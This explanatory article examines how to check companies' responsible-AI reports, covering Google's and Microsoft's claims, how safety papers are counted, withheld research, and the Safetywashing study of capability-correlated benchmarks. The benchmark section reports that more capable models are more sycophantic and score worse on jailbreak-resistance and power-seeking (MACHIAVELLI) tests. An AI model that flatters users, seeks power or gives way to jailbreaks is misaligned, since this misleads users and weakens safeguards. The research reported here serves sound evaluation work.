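# Checking what companies report about their AI safety research, partnerships and certifications

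## What do responsible-AI reports claim, and what would count as checking them?

A responsible-AI report is a document that a company publishes voluntarily to describe how it governs and tests its artificial intelligence. Most of the text covers procedure: the company's principles, the reviews a product must pass before launch, the tests that staff and outsiders run, and the company's dealings with researchers, governments and industry bodies. Google and Microsoft each publish one a year. Google's *Responsible AI*, the blog post that introduced the February 2025 edition, dates the series to 2019 and counts that edition as the sixth. Microsoft began later, and its *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes its newest report as the third. Google calls its February 2025 edition the 2024 report, but *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, by two of its vice presidents, Richardson and King (2026),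 names the next edition for the year it came out. As a result, Google has no "2025 report", although no edition is missing.

The intended readers of responsible-AI reports are mostly people who have to decide whether to trust the company. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes sharing information as a "stabilizing signal for regulators, customers, and users alike".

No law prescribes the form of these reports, whereas a California statute, AB 2013, requires the training-data summaries that Microsoft also publishes. Each company chooses its report's headings, measures and period, and can change them the following year. The closest thing to a common format is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, hosts the framework's questionnaire, and answering it is voluntary. Microsoft says more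 than 50 organisations have pledged to answer the second version, which came out in May 2026.

A shared questionnaire gives every company the same questions, but the answers are still self-reports, meaning statements whose only source is the company. Google filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) two months after its February report and reused much of the wording, including the sentence about taking "a scientific approach to mapping AI risks", so finding that sentence in both reports does not corroborate it.

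### A page of outcomes

Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) lists six statements on page 4 under the heading "Summary of our responsible AI outcomes to date". Different kinds of statement need different evidence. Inputs are what a company spends, such as money or staff time. Activities are things people did, such as writing papers, running exercises or joining organizations. An attestation is a certificate or rating from another party. An outcome, in the sense that matters for safety, is a measurement of how the systems behave, such as how often a model gives dangerous instructions when a user tries to extract them.

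| Statement on the page | Kind | What the statement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety | Activity | Which papers; Google lists 19 titles in the report |
| Partnerships with nine named bodies | Activity | What Google does in each |
| $120 million for AI education and training | Input | How much Google has spent; a later page has the sum as "committed" |
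| 19,000 security professionals have taken Google's risk self-assessment | Activity | What they did with the results, which concern their own organisations' systems |
| Certification of the Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace "through the ISO/IEC 42001 process" | Attestation | Which activities within each product the certificate covers |
| A "mature" rating for Google Cloud AI in a third-party evaluation | Attestation | The scale, and who set it |

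ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. The nine partner bodies range from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to the Ad Council, which makes public-service advertising.

That makes one input, three activities and two attestations. Despite the heading, the page contains no outcome in the sense just given.

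Microsoft's totals also mostly count activity. From July 2025 to June 2026 the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative-AI products and features before release, along with more than 450 "Sensitive Uses", its term for applications that could seriously affect someone's health, rights or prospects. Its red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, ran more than 100 operations in 2025. Microsoft also publishes figures on reported problems. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 13% of the cases as "AI-derived harm", which would be about 80, and 28% as not a vulnerability. These figures come closer to measuring outcomes, but they also depend on how hard people look for problems, so a rise would not necessarily mean that the products had got worse.

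Activities are easy to count and seldom make a company look bad, which probably explains some of the imbalance. A more legitimate reason is that a safety score means little without an agreed way to measure safety. Microsoft concedes that nobody can properly assess progress while every organisation measures AI risks differently.

### Four questions

A reader can put the same four questions to any statement of this sort:

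1. Is it true?
2. What does it cover?
3. Did it change what the company does?
4. Does it bear on how safe the systems are?

Google's "mature" rating is easy to trace because the sources are few and public. Google's summary page links to *Coalfire evaluates Google Cloud AI*, a post by two Google directors, Manfra and Godfrey. They write that Google "invited" Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, to measure its processes against ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The word "mature" appears in their headline and in a remark by a Coalfire assessor, who called Google's AI principles "a mature foundation for AI development". They give no scale or score. The assessor also said those principles went back more than a decade, although Google first published them in 2018.

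Coalfire's own account is more informative. *Coalfire Partners with Google Cloud to Assess AI Governance and Security Risks* (Pote, Shurbutt and colleagues, 2024) describes work done in late 2023 on one platform, Vertex AI, which customers use to build AI applications. The assessors broke the NIST framework into 72 objectives. For the ISO standard, they held interviews in a mock certification audit, a format in which they sort any gaps into major and minor nonconformities. The article gives no count of the gaps at Google and doesn't mention a "mature" rating.

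Both firms describe an outside assessment, so one did take place, but little in the public record supports calling the result a rating. The assessment covered one platform and was done more than a year before Google's summary attached it to "Google Cloud AI". Manfra and Godfrey write that the exercise helped Google improve its security, though they don't name an improvement. Pote and colleagues mention that Google had added an analysis of AI harms to its existing risk process, but they don't present this as a result of their visit. As for the safety of the systems, they looked at how Google monitors its models for inaccurate or unfair outputs, but neither account includes a measurement of the outputs themselves.

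Companies offer more evidence that they did safety work than that the work changed what they did, and evidence of change is better when it is specific. Google writes that its safety research "directly informs" its launch evaluations, but does not name there a launch that any paper changed. Microsoft gives a more specific example. Testers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, noticed that it could put children into scenes where the user had not asked for them, such as when the prompt was about people on a trampoline. The team tightened a filter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. We have only Microsoft's word for this, but the account includes a finding, a decision and a drawback, and an outsider with access to the product could at least try the filter.

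For the fourth question, a reader would want the test, the score and the threshold the company set beforehand, preferably with an earlier model's score for comparison. The reports tend to leave out part of this. In a case study on Gemma, its family of openly downloadable models, Google says the safety results were "within acceptable thresholds for meeting internal policies" but gives neither the results nor the thresholds. It also says a Gemma model achieved "strong external results" on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons. It doesn't give the grade, although two pages later it praises the benchmark for clear grade-based reporting. Microsoft's reviewers checked more than 2,000 images from MAI-Image-2 by hand and found "only a very small number" potentially harmful, but Microsoft doesn't give the number.

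Google refers readers to its model cards, short technical documents on each model, for the Gemma evaluations. The progress report is partly an index, so Google may have published numbers elsewhere that the report leaves out.

### Who does the checking

Auditors classify checks by who carries them out. In a first-party check, the company examines itself, as Google does with its red teams and Microsoft does with its pre-release reviews. A second-party check comes from someone with a stake in the result, such as a bank that inspects a software supplier before signing a contract. A third-party check comes from an independent body.

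Assurance is a narrower idea than any of these. It means a stated conclusion by someone other than the report's author, after examining evidence, on whether a claim holds. (Google also uses the word for a class of model evaluations tied to a particular stage of development, as in Google's *ai responsibility 2024 update* (2024), and a reader shouldn't take that usage for an outside verdict.)

Much outside involvement falls short of assurance. Members of an industry coalition, for example, may never have examined each other's work. Google reports in its Hiroshima filing that external groups, including a government body, tested its Gemini 1.5 model with methods they designed themselves. That testing is a real check, but the groups gave their results to Google's internal team and governance groups, so readers of the filing see Google's account of the testing, not the testers' conclusions.

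Independence also comes in degrees. Coalfire is a third party in the sense that it is a separate company, but it also sells AI advisory services, and in April 2026 it announced that it would integrate its compliance software with a Google Cloud product (Coalfire, 2026). The deal came more than two years after the assessment and is not evidence that the assessors were lenient with Google. It does show that readers can learn little about the two firms' business relations from the phrase "third-party".

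Neither of Google's two most recent reports includes an assurance statement covering the whole report. Readers have to rely on Google's word for any claim that has no outside record.

### What the document alone can show

Readers can check some claims using only the report itself. In the foreword to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company mentions forecasting floods for 700 million people. On page 10, it describes the forecasts as covering floods "impacting over 2 billion people across 150 countries". The two figures seem contradictory but may not be.

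The smaller figure dates from November 2024, when Matias (2024) gave it for about 100 countries in *How we're helping partners with improved and expanded AI-based flood forecasting*. He explained that Google's public flood map showed forecasts only where physical river gauges let the company verify the model. He also announced a wider layer of "virtual gauges" in 150 countries for researchers and experts. That layer includes places where Google had not validated the model's quality, according to Google Research's *An improved flood forecasting AI model, trained and evaluated globally*. The larger figure matches Google Research's *Flood Forecasting* page, which describes the 2 billion as people in areas "at risk for significant flood events", a weaker description than "impacting".

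The 700 million figure may cover only people living where Google can verify its forecasts, while the 2 billion covers everyone living where it makes them. Or the service may have grown without Google updating the foreword. The report doesn't give enough information to tell which. WorldPop, the source of Google's population data, explains that Google calculated the 700 million by laying flood-risk maps over a map of where people live, so it isn't a count of people who received a warning.

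Google's published counts of its safety exercises can't be used to calculate how fast testing grew. In February 2025 Google reported over 150 exercises by its Content Adversarial Red Team, which tries to provoke harmful outputs, but didn't say when the count began. A year later it reported over 350 "in 2025 alone". Google doesn't define an "exercise" in either report, so the two counts may not measure the same thing.

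Microsoft's figure of 2,500 reviews raises a similar difficulty. In different places, Microsoft describes them as reviews it conducted, releases it assessed, and cases that teams submitted for expert guidance. A submitted case is not the same as a completed review. Microsoft also does not give, alongside the total, the number of launches that reviewers stopped or changed, which would help more with the third question than the total does.

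Comparing the 2025 and 2026 editions of Google's report shows what a company is free to leave out. Google built the 2025 report around the four functions of the NIST framework (govern, map, measure, manage). For 2026 it used its own seven-layer scheme, ranging from research to governance forums. The 2026 report has no summary page, and the total number of papers, the ISO/IEC 42001 certification and the "mature" rating appear nowhere in its 16 pages. Google names two of the nine partner bodies in the text: the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets a standard for labelling the origin of images and other media, and the Coalition for Secure AI.

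Google's report now also names outside testers, including Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of Google senior managers and board members of its parent company Alphabet, that advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of more general AI. The additions also include four pages on benefits such as genome research, flood warnings and eye screening. Google defends the wider scope in the foreword: "Responsibility is not only about stopping bad outcomes." Even if that is true, a million eye screenings are not evidence about the safety of a chatbot.

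The omissions prove little by themselves, since a figure can disappear because the work behind it stopped or because an editor thought readers had already seen it. But they prevent readers from following any one measure from year to year. Of the six statements on the 2025 summary page, only the partnerships reappear, and only in part. The body that issued Google's ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could confirm whether the company still holds them.

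## How can an outsider check a claimed number of safety papers?

Google published neither a full list of the safety papers counted on its 2025 summary page nor a rule for what belongs on the list. Of the six statements on that page, the number of papers looks the easiest to check, because papers are public and carry names and dates. But an outsider has to choose a rule before counting, and reasonable rules give very different totals.

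### Where "more than 300" comes from

Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) stated that, as of May 2024, the company's researchers had published more than 300 papers on "Responsible AI" since 2012. It said the papers could be found in the publications repository of Google Research and the archive of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. In February 2025 Google again gave a total of more than 300, this time without a start date.

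Google also describes the papers' subject inconsistently. The 2025 summary page says they concern "AI responsibility and safety topics", and four pages later they concern "responsible AI topics". But the page before the summary calls the same 300 papers "risk research" covering new model capabilities, emerging risks and misuse, which is a narrower and more impressive claim. Google's 2024 timeline of responsible-AI research included high-fidelity speech synthesis, which would be hard to describe as risk research.

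Google had published such counts for years, in its annual reports and in a 2022 blog post, and they don't form a series:

| Published | Count | Subject | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 200 papers and articles | Ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy and security | Since the previous report |
| 2021 | More than 500 papers | Responsible innovation | Since 2018 |
| 2022, blog post | More than 200 papers | Responsible AI | Not given |
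| 2022, annual report | 166 papers | Responsible AI | 2022 |
| 2023 | More than 200 publications | Responsible AI | Since 2012 |
| May 2024 | More than 300 papers | Responsible AI | Since 2012 |
| February 2025 | More than 300 papers | AI responsibility and safety | Not given |

Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) gives the highest total, more than 500 papers on responsible innovation out of more than 3,300 on all subjects. Less than three years later, Google reported a lower figure, even though the new count started six years earlier than the old one. Either Google had narrowed its definition or it was counting a different collection. The unit may also have changed, since Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) counted articles along with papers.

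The totals for 2022 and 2023 are also hard to reconcile. Google put more than 200 papers into a public collection in early 2022, according to its *An update on our work in responsible innovation*. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) counts 166 papers published that year. Allowing for a little overlap, that makes roughly 360. Yet its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) puts the company's online database at "more than 200 publications since 2012". If the database grew out of the 2022 collection, the totals probably differ because Google had "curated" that collection, including only some of its papers.

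Some of the rise from 200 to 300 may come from papers that already existed but that Google had not counted before. Google counted one database for the 2023 figure and added DeepMind's archive for the May 2024 figure.

This history shows that readers can't measure progress by subtracting one of these figures from another. It doesn't suggest that Google inflated the number, since a company trying to impress its readers would have kept the figure of 500.

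### Running totals and yearly totals

Readers can easily confuse a running total, which counts everything since a start date, with a yearly total when a company leaves out the period, as Google did in 2025. A total of 300 papers over the roughly twelve years to May 2024 averages about 25 a year, far below Google's own yearly counts. Google reported more than 75 responsible-AI papers in a year in an early blog post, and more than 200 papers and articles in twelve months in a later one. At the later rate, the company would have passed 300 in a year and a half.

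A running total can't fall, so it stays impressive even if the company stops publishing. To work out a year's output from it, a reader needs two exact totals with the same start date and the same definition. Google reported "more than 300" papers in both May 2024 and February 2025. It plainly kept publishing in between, since its 2025 report lists 19 recent titles dated June 2024 to January 2025, but a reader can't calculate how many papers it added because "more than 300" could mean 301 or 390.

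Google reported over 150 red-team exercises in one report and over 350 in the next, but only the 350 is a yearly total. If the 150 built up over several years, treating both as yearly totals would understate the growth in testing. The yearly pace would seem to have a little more than doubled, when it may have risen by much more.

In its 2026 report, Google replaced the total with descriptions of individual papers by month, such as a March 2025 framework for testing how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. This is an improvement because an outsider can look up each of these papers. But they still can't tell how many other papers there were.

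### Five decisions behind any count

Several researchers have counted safety papers, though none set out to check Google's figure. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covered Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities. A public dataset from 2026 sorts every paper accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), and *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) did something similar for ten conferences. Anyone checking a company's number has to decide, as these researchers did, where to look, which dates to use, what counts as safety, which papers belong to the company, and when two documents are the same paper.

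An outsider can look for papers on the company's own publications page, arXiv and OpenAlex. The company's page includes reports that never went to a journal or conference, but the company chooses what to put there and how to label it. arXiv, a free server where researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication, has much wider coverage. Delaney and colleagues searched it with a program that looked for particular terms in titles, which could miss relevant papers with unexpected titles. OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, supplies affiliations and citation counts ready for analysis, but it has large gaps. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in it.

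They filled the gap by collecting research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including research blog posts, but did not do the same for Google, Meta or Microsoft. A blog post could therefore count as research for Anthropic and OpenAI, while the other three companies got credit only for work listed in OpenAlex.

A paper may have a preprint date, a conference date and a journal date. The months on Google's 2025 list begin in June 2024, but the list includes a paper on how young people in India and the United States decide what to trust online, which had been on arXiv since May. The choice of date hardly matters for a total going back to 2012, but it can move a paper from one year to the next in a yearly total, so two careful people can get different answers without either making a mistake.

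The choice of what counts as safety research probably matters most. Delaney and colleagues counted only technical research that helps developers build systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. Strauss and colleagues counted "safety and reliability" research, which includes policy, privacy, bias and the effects of products already on the market. Silva put each paper into a single class and separated safety (misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk) from ethics (which includes discrimination and loss of privacy).

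How many of Google's 19 titles count as safety papers depends on the definition. Judging by the titles, a paper on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones would count under any of these definitions, as would two on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A toolbox for finding health-equity harms in language models would count for Strauss and colleagues, but Silva would probably class it as ethics. The list also includes the technical paper for Imagen 3, an image generator, perhaps because that paper contains the model's safety documentation. Two other items are a policy piece about using AI in science, which is hard to fit under any definition of safety, and a post from Google's security blog, which isn't a paper.

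Silva calls the definitions the study's "main design decision" and argues that the usual one is not neutral. Of the 2,182 papers classified as safety research, eight mentioned race. A company whose researchers worked mainly on racial bias would score close to zero under the usual definition and very well under Google's. Readers can debate which definition is better only if the company says which one it used.

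How a counter applies the definition also affects the count. Delaney and colleagues read titles and abstracts themselves and used a language model as a check. Strauss and colleagues first filtered by keywords, including "control", "testing" and "evaluation", which appear in papers on almost any subject. This only halved their collection. A language model then removed about two-thirds of the remaining papers, so the model largely decided which papers met the definition. Their paper names three different OpenAI models for this step in different places, which would make it hard to repeat exactly.

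**Whose paper it is.** Most papers have several authors, often from different institutions. There are three common ways to assign them:

- Under an any-affiliation rule, a company gets full credit for each paper with at least one of its employees among the authors.
- Under a first-author rule, it gets credit only when the first-named author, who in this field has usually done most of the work, is an employee.
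- Under a fractional count, it gets the share of the paper that matches its share of the authors.

Here is how one company would fare with five invented papers:

| Paper | Authors | Of these, from the company | First author from | Any affiliation | First author | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | The company | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 5 | 1 | A university | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 10 | 2 | The company | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
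| D | 2 | 1 | A rival company | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E | 8 | 6 | A university | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | | | | **5** | **2** | **2.65** |

The company can truthfully claim five papers, although its staff led two of them and its share of the authorship adds up to 2.65 papers. The first-author rule gives the company no credit for paper E, where it supplied six of the eight authors, but full credit for paper C, where it supplied two of ten. The fractional count gives the same credit for running the experiments as for commenting on a draft. Under the any-affiliation rule, the rival also claims paper D in full, so the companies' totals add up to more papers than exist.

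The counting rule changes the totals just as much with real papers. In the 2026 conference dataset, Google DeepMind has authors on 107 safety papers but led 42 of them. Strauss and colleagues counted 383 safety papers with at least one author from the five companies, and 255 after the fractional adjustment. The universities' total fell further, from 795 to 438, so the fractional rule makes the companies' output look larger relative to the universities'. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if the first author worked for the company or if the company had published it on its website.

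Google doesn't give its rule. "Our researchers have published" fits any affiliation best, and that is also the rule that produces the largest number.

The same research may be counted more than once if it appears as a preprint, a conference paper and a blog post. Strauss and colleagues merged entries with the same title and generally kept the peer-reviewed version, but titles can change between versions. In the conference dataset, the program could not find the full text of 45 ICML 2026 papers because their final titles were too different. Someone matching by title alone would count each of those papers twice if both versions were in the collection.

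### What the counts found, and what they missed

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers from the three companies for January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the human feedback that developers use to train models, and 19 were about interpretability. Ten dealt with robustness, meaning good behaviour on unusual inputs, and nine with safety evaluations. The remaining 11 were spread over five topics. The study found no papers on two other topics, the safety of several AI systems interacting and ways of controlling a model that its developer doesn't trust. These figures are too old to show what the companies publish today.

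They also had to correct their own count, because a fault in their code had wrongly excluded some relevant arXiv papers from the first version. They issued a corrected version in September 2024. They had put the list of papers, the categories and the code online, so a reader can go through the corrected list paper by paper, which nobody outside Google can do with the company's 300.

Delaney and colleagues' count of 80 does not show that Google exaggerated its own figure. They left out work by Google Brain, the company's other large AI group, from before it merged with DeepMind in April 2023, and all work from the rest of Google. Their count covered less than three years and excluded most work on fairness and privacy by design. They also point out that they could not see unpublished research.

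Strauss and colleagues examined a broader set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety and reliability. Their summary table lists 383 safety papers for the companies and 2,157 papers in a row labelled "All Generative AI". The table adds up to 9,439 only if that second row excludes the safety papers, which makes the companies' total 2,540 and their safety share about 15%. Dividing 383 by 2,157 would overstate the share at nearly 18%. After adjusting for authorship, Strauss and colleagues put the share at 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities.

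They also report that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. This is a share of all the companies' generative-AI papers, after the authorship adjustment, though a reader could easily mistake it for a share of their safety papers. The figure also depends on keywords. Those listed for medicine are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper about doctors and patients might be missed. The true share is probably higher, but the universities' 6% came from the same keywords, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than the 4% itself.

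A missing paper can distort a citation total much more than a paper count. The collection lacks a paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. It includes only an earlier version of the paper, under another title and with no citation data. This makes almost no difference to the number of papers counted, but the missing citations would have raised OpenAI's total in the study, 17,709, by nearly three-quarters.

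The 2026 conference dataset has the clearest rule for what counts, because it includes only papers that a conference accepted. Of its 55,794 papers, 2,328 (4.2%) were about AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure was calculated without NeurIPS. The dataset leaves out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, company reports and blog posts, and much safety research appears in those forms. The analysis of authors' affiliations missed an estimated 10% of them, so Google DeepMind's count of 107 papers is a minimum.

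Silva found 2,182 safety papers among 69,290 at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, with the share rising from 0.5% to 6.4%. Over the same six years, the three-conference dataset has 1,320 safety papers out of 41,114. Safety papers make up just over 3% of the total in both. This agreement is encouraging, but both counts include the same three conferences and use a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, so they could contain the same errors.

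These counts don't confirm Google's claim, but it is probably true, mostly because its terms are so loose. The conference dataset includes more than 100 Google DeepMind papers from three conferences, using a narrow definition of safety and leaving out the rest of Google. Adding work on fairness, privacy and explainability, papers published elsewhere, and the years back to 2012 could bring the figure past 300. The total may be much higher than 300 under a definition as broad as Google's, but it could well be lower under a narrow definition and a first-author rule.

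### What a company would have to publish

An outsider can check such a number only if the company publishes the list of papers it counted. Google has come close to doing this. The contents page of its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) shows an appendix of research publications and tools, and a year later Google used an appendix to describe some of that year's 200-odd papers and articles. The links to the two archives in the 2024 report are of limited use because staff add, remove and relabel papers, so a reader who counts the entries today isn't counting what Google counted in May 2024.

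The list would need a date on which the company froze it. Each entry should have a title, a permanent link, the authors with their affiliations, and the date when the work first became public. The company would also have to state its rules:

1. which topics qualify, with a few borderline cases and the reasons for including or rejecting them;
2. how many of the authors, or which of them, must work for the company;
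3. whether technical reports and blog posts count;
4. how it treats several versions of the same work.

If a company listed its safety papers with their authors' affiliations and its counting rules, it could give an exact total and show separately how many papers it had added since the last report. Readers who disliked the rules could apply their own. For example, someone who thinks fairness research isn't safety research could remove those papers, and someone who prefers fractional counting could calculate the total from the affiliations.

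Checking the list wouldn't take long either. Suppose a company lists 300 papers, and an outsider draws 30 at random and reads each one to check that it meets the company's rules. If more than a tenth of the list broke the rules, the chance of finding no bad entry among the 30 would be under 5%. The sample can't reveal papers the company forgot to include, but omissions don't weaken a claim of "more than 300".

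## What does published research reveal about a company's safety effort?

If a company publishes its list and every paper on it meets the stated rules, readers can tell how much safety research the company has made public. To judge how hard it works on safety, they would also need to know how much other research it does and how much of each kind it leaves unpublished.

### Safety's share of the published work

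The January 2026 blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared three companies by the share of their output that concerned safety. Its author wrote a program that collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (going back to 2016), 86 from Anthropic's (going back to 2021) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index (which starts in 2023). A Google language model then read the titles and estimated the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities (what a model is able to do) or something else. The author rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of yeses changed over time.

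The share of Anthropic's posts that were about safety fell, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. The author called Anthropic's fall the biggest surprise in the data and concluded that the company's reputation for safety was mostly left over from 2023. But the author also noted that Anthropic may have been doing as much safety research as before while its product teams posted more. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so one or two posts could change its share a lot.

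A reader soon pointed out that the program had apparently missed Anthropic's alignment blog, a separate site where the company publishes much of its technical safety work. The reader used an Anthropic model to help list 15 missing entries, including a report on a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. That is a large number compared with the 86 entries the program found, and those from 2025 belong at the end of the curve, where they would raise it most. The author agreed that a second version was needed.

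Another critic argued that the share can't be worked out from public data at all, an objection that adding the missing posts would not answer. AI companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so nobody outside knows the total that safety research should be divided by. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports that developers increasingly withhold the training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts of the most capable systems. DeepMind also publishes a good deal of natural science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't reflect its priorities for language models.

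The share of a company's published research that is about safety can be misleading. Suppose a company completes 100 pieces of research in a year, 20 on safety and 80 on other subjects. It publishes 16 of the safety pieces and 16 of the others, so safety makes up half of its published research but only a fifth of all its research. The next year it does the same work and again publishes 16 safety pieces, but it publishes 32 of the others. Safety's share of its published research falls to a third. From outside, this would look much like Anthropic's falling curve.

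Raw totals have a different bias, towards large, long-established companies. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that Google and Microsoft had led the industry in publications and citations over the previous 13 years. A young company would look inactive by comparison, whatever its priorities. Citations show influence. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the American universities they tracked. But citations are a poor guide to effort, because one widely used paper can collect more of them than fifty careful ones.

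### What companies hold back

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to passages carried in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today, the Google work that introduced the design behind current language models. DeepMind replied that the rules meant researchers learned early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us.

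An embargo of this kind mainly delays the publication of capability research, so it would raise safety research's share of published work without anyone doing more safety research.

The newspaper's sources also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If some of that was safety research, a count of DeepMind's papers understates how much its staff did, and the published papers give too favourable a picture of what the staff found. All these accounts come from one Financial Times article, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

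OpenAI faced a similar complaint at the end of 2025, though about economics rather than safety. WIRED reported that the company had become "guarded" about publishing unwelcome findings from its economists, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. According to Landymore's *Closed Book*, four people told WIRED that the dispute had led at least two of the economics staff to quit. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. OpenAI denied the accusation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, argued in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

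In a later report, anonymous sources told a journalist that Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, had killed or sidelined studies on subjects including AI's environmental impact and how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions. Saunders notes in *AI Politics 13* that this was the article's only claim based on anonymous sources. OpenAI also publishes some unflattering findings. An OpenAI report from August 2026 included a graph showing that use of its products inside large companies had stopped growing in the last months of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The evidence suggests that OpenAI is selective about which bad news it publishes, which is a weaker charge than suppressing it.

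Companies also have good reasons to withhold safety research. If a paper describes a new way past a model's safeguards, attackers could use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain the information that the safeguards are meant to withhold, and a full description of a monitoring system could help an attacker work out what it doesn't detect. A company that does excellent work in these areas might therefore publish little of it.

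Companies can cite "security" and "trade secrets" to withhold embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones. According to a Reuters report described by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what external evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A company could ease the suspicion that it is hiding embarrassing results without revealing anything dangerous. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results, so that a missing result is at least noticeable. An AI company could likewise list the safety studies it starts and later state, for each one it doesn't publish, whether the reason was security, commercial secrecy or an inconclusive result.

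### Whether a "safety" result is about safety

A paper can also be public and correctly counted but provide little evidence of safety work, because it improves the model's general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. They devised a test for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks researchers use to score models.

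The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that differs most between models. If B is the table of rescaled results and PC₁ is the list of weights, the score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.

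Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, counting higher scores as safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, zero means no relation, and minus 100% means the order is reversed. They also compared the safety rankings with the amount of computation used to train each model. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

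| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions on long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
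| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

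Around half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked general capability, so a company could improve its results on them just by training a bigger model. On the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, more capable models scored worse, because they more often told users what they wanted to hear and knew more about dangerous subjects.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always states 99%, the first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. Researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result, where lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, it equals the squared calibration error plus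 a(1 − a), where a is the share of right answers. The first model scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the second 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.10, so the overconfident model scores better because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, against 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

The paper also found that Google DeepMind had used a benchmark in this misleading way. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the text leaves the answer open and another where the text supplies it. The second set is included for comparison and mostly tests reading, with a capability correlation of 76.8%. Google DeepMind reported its results on that set as a safety measure.

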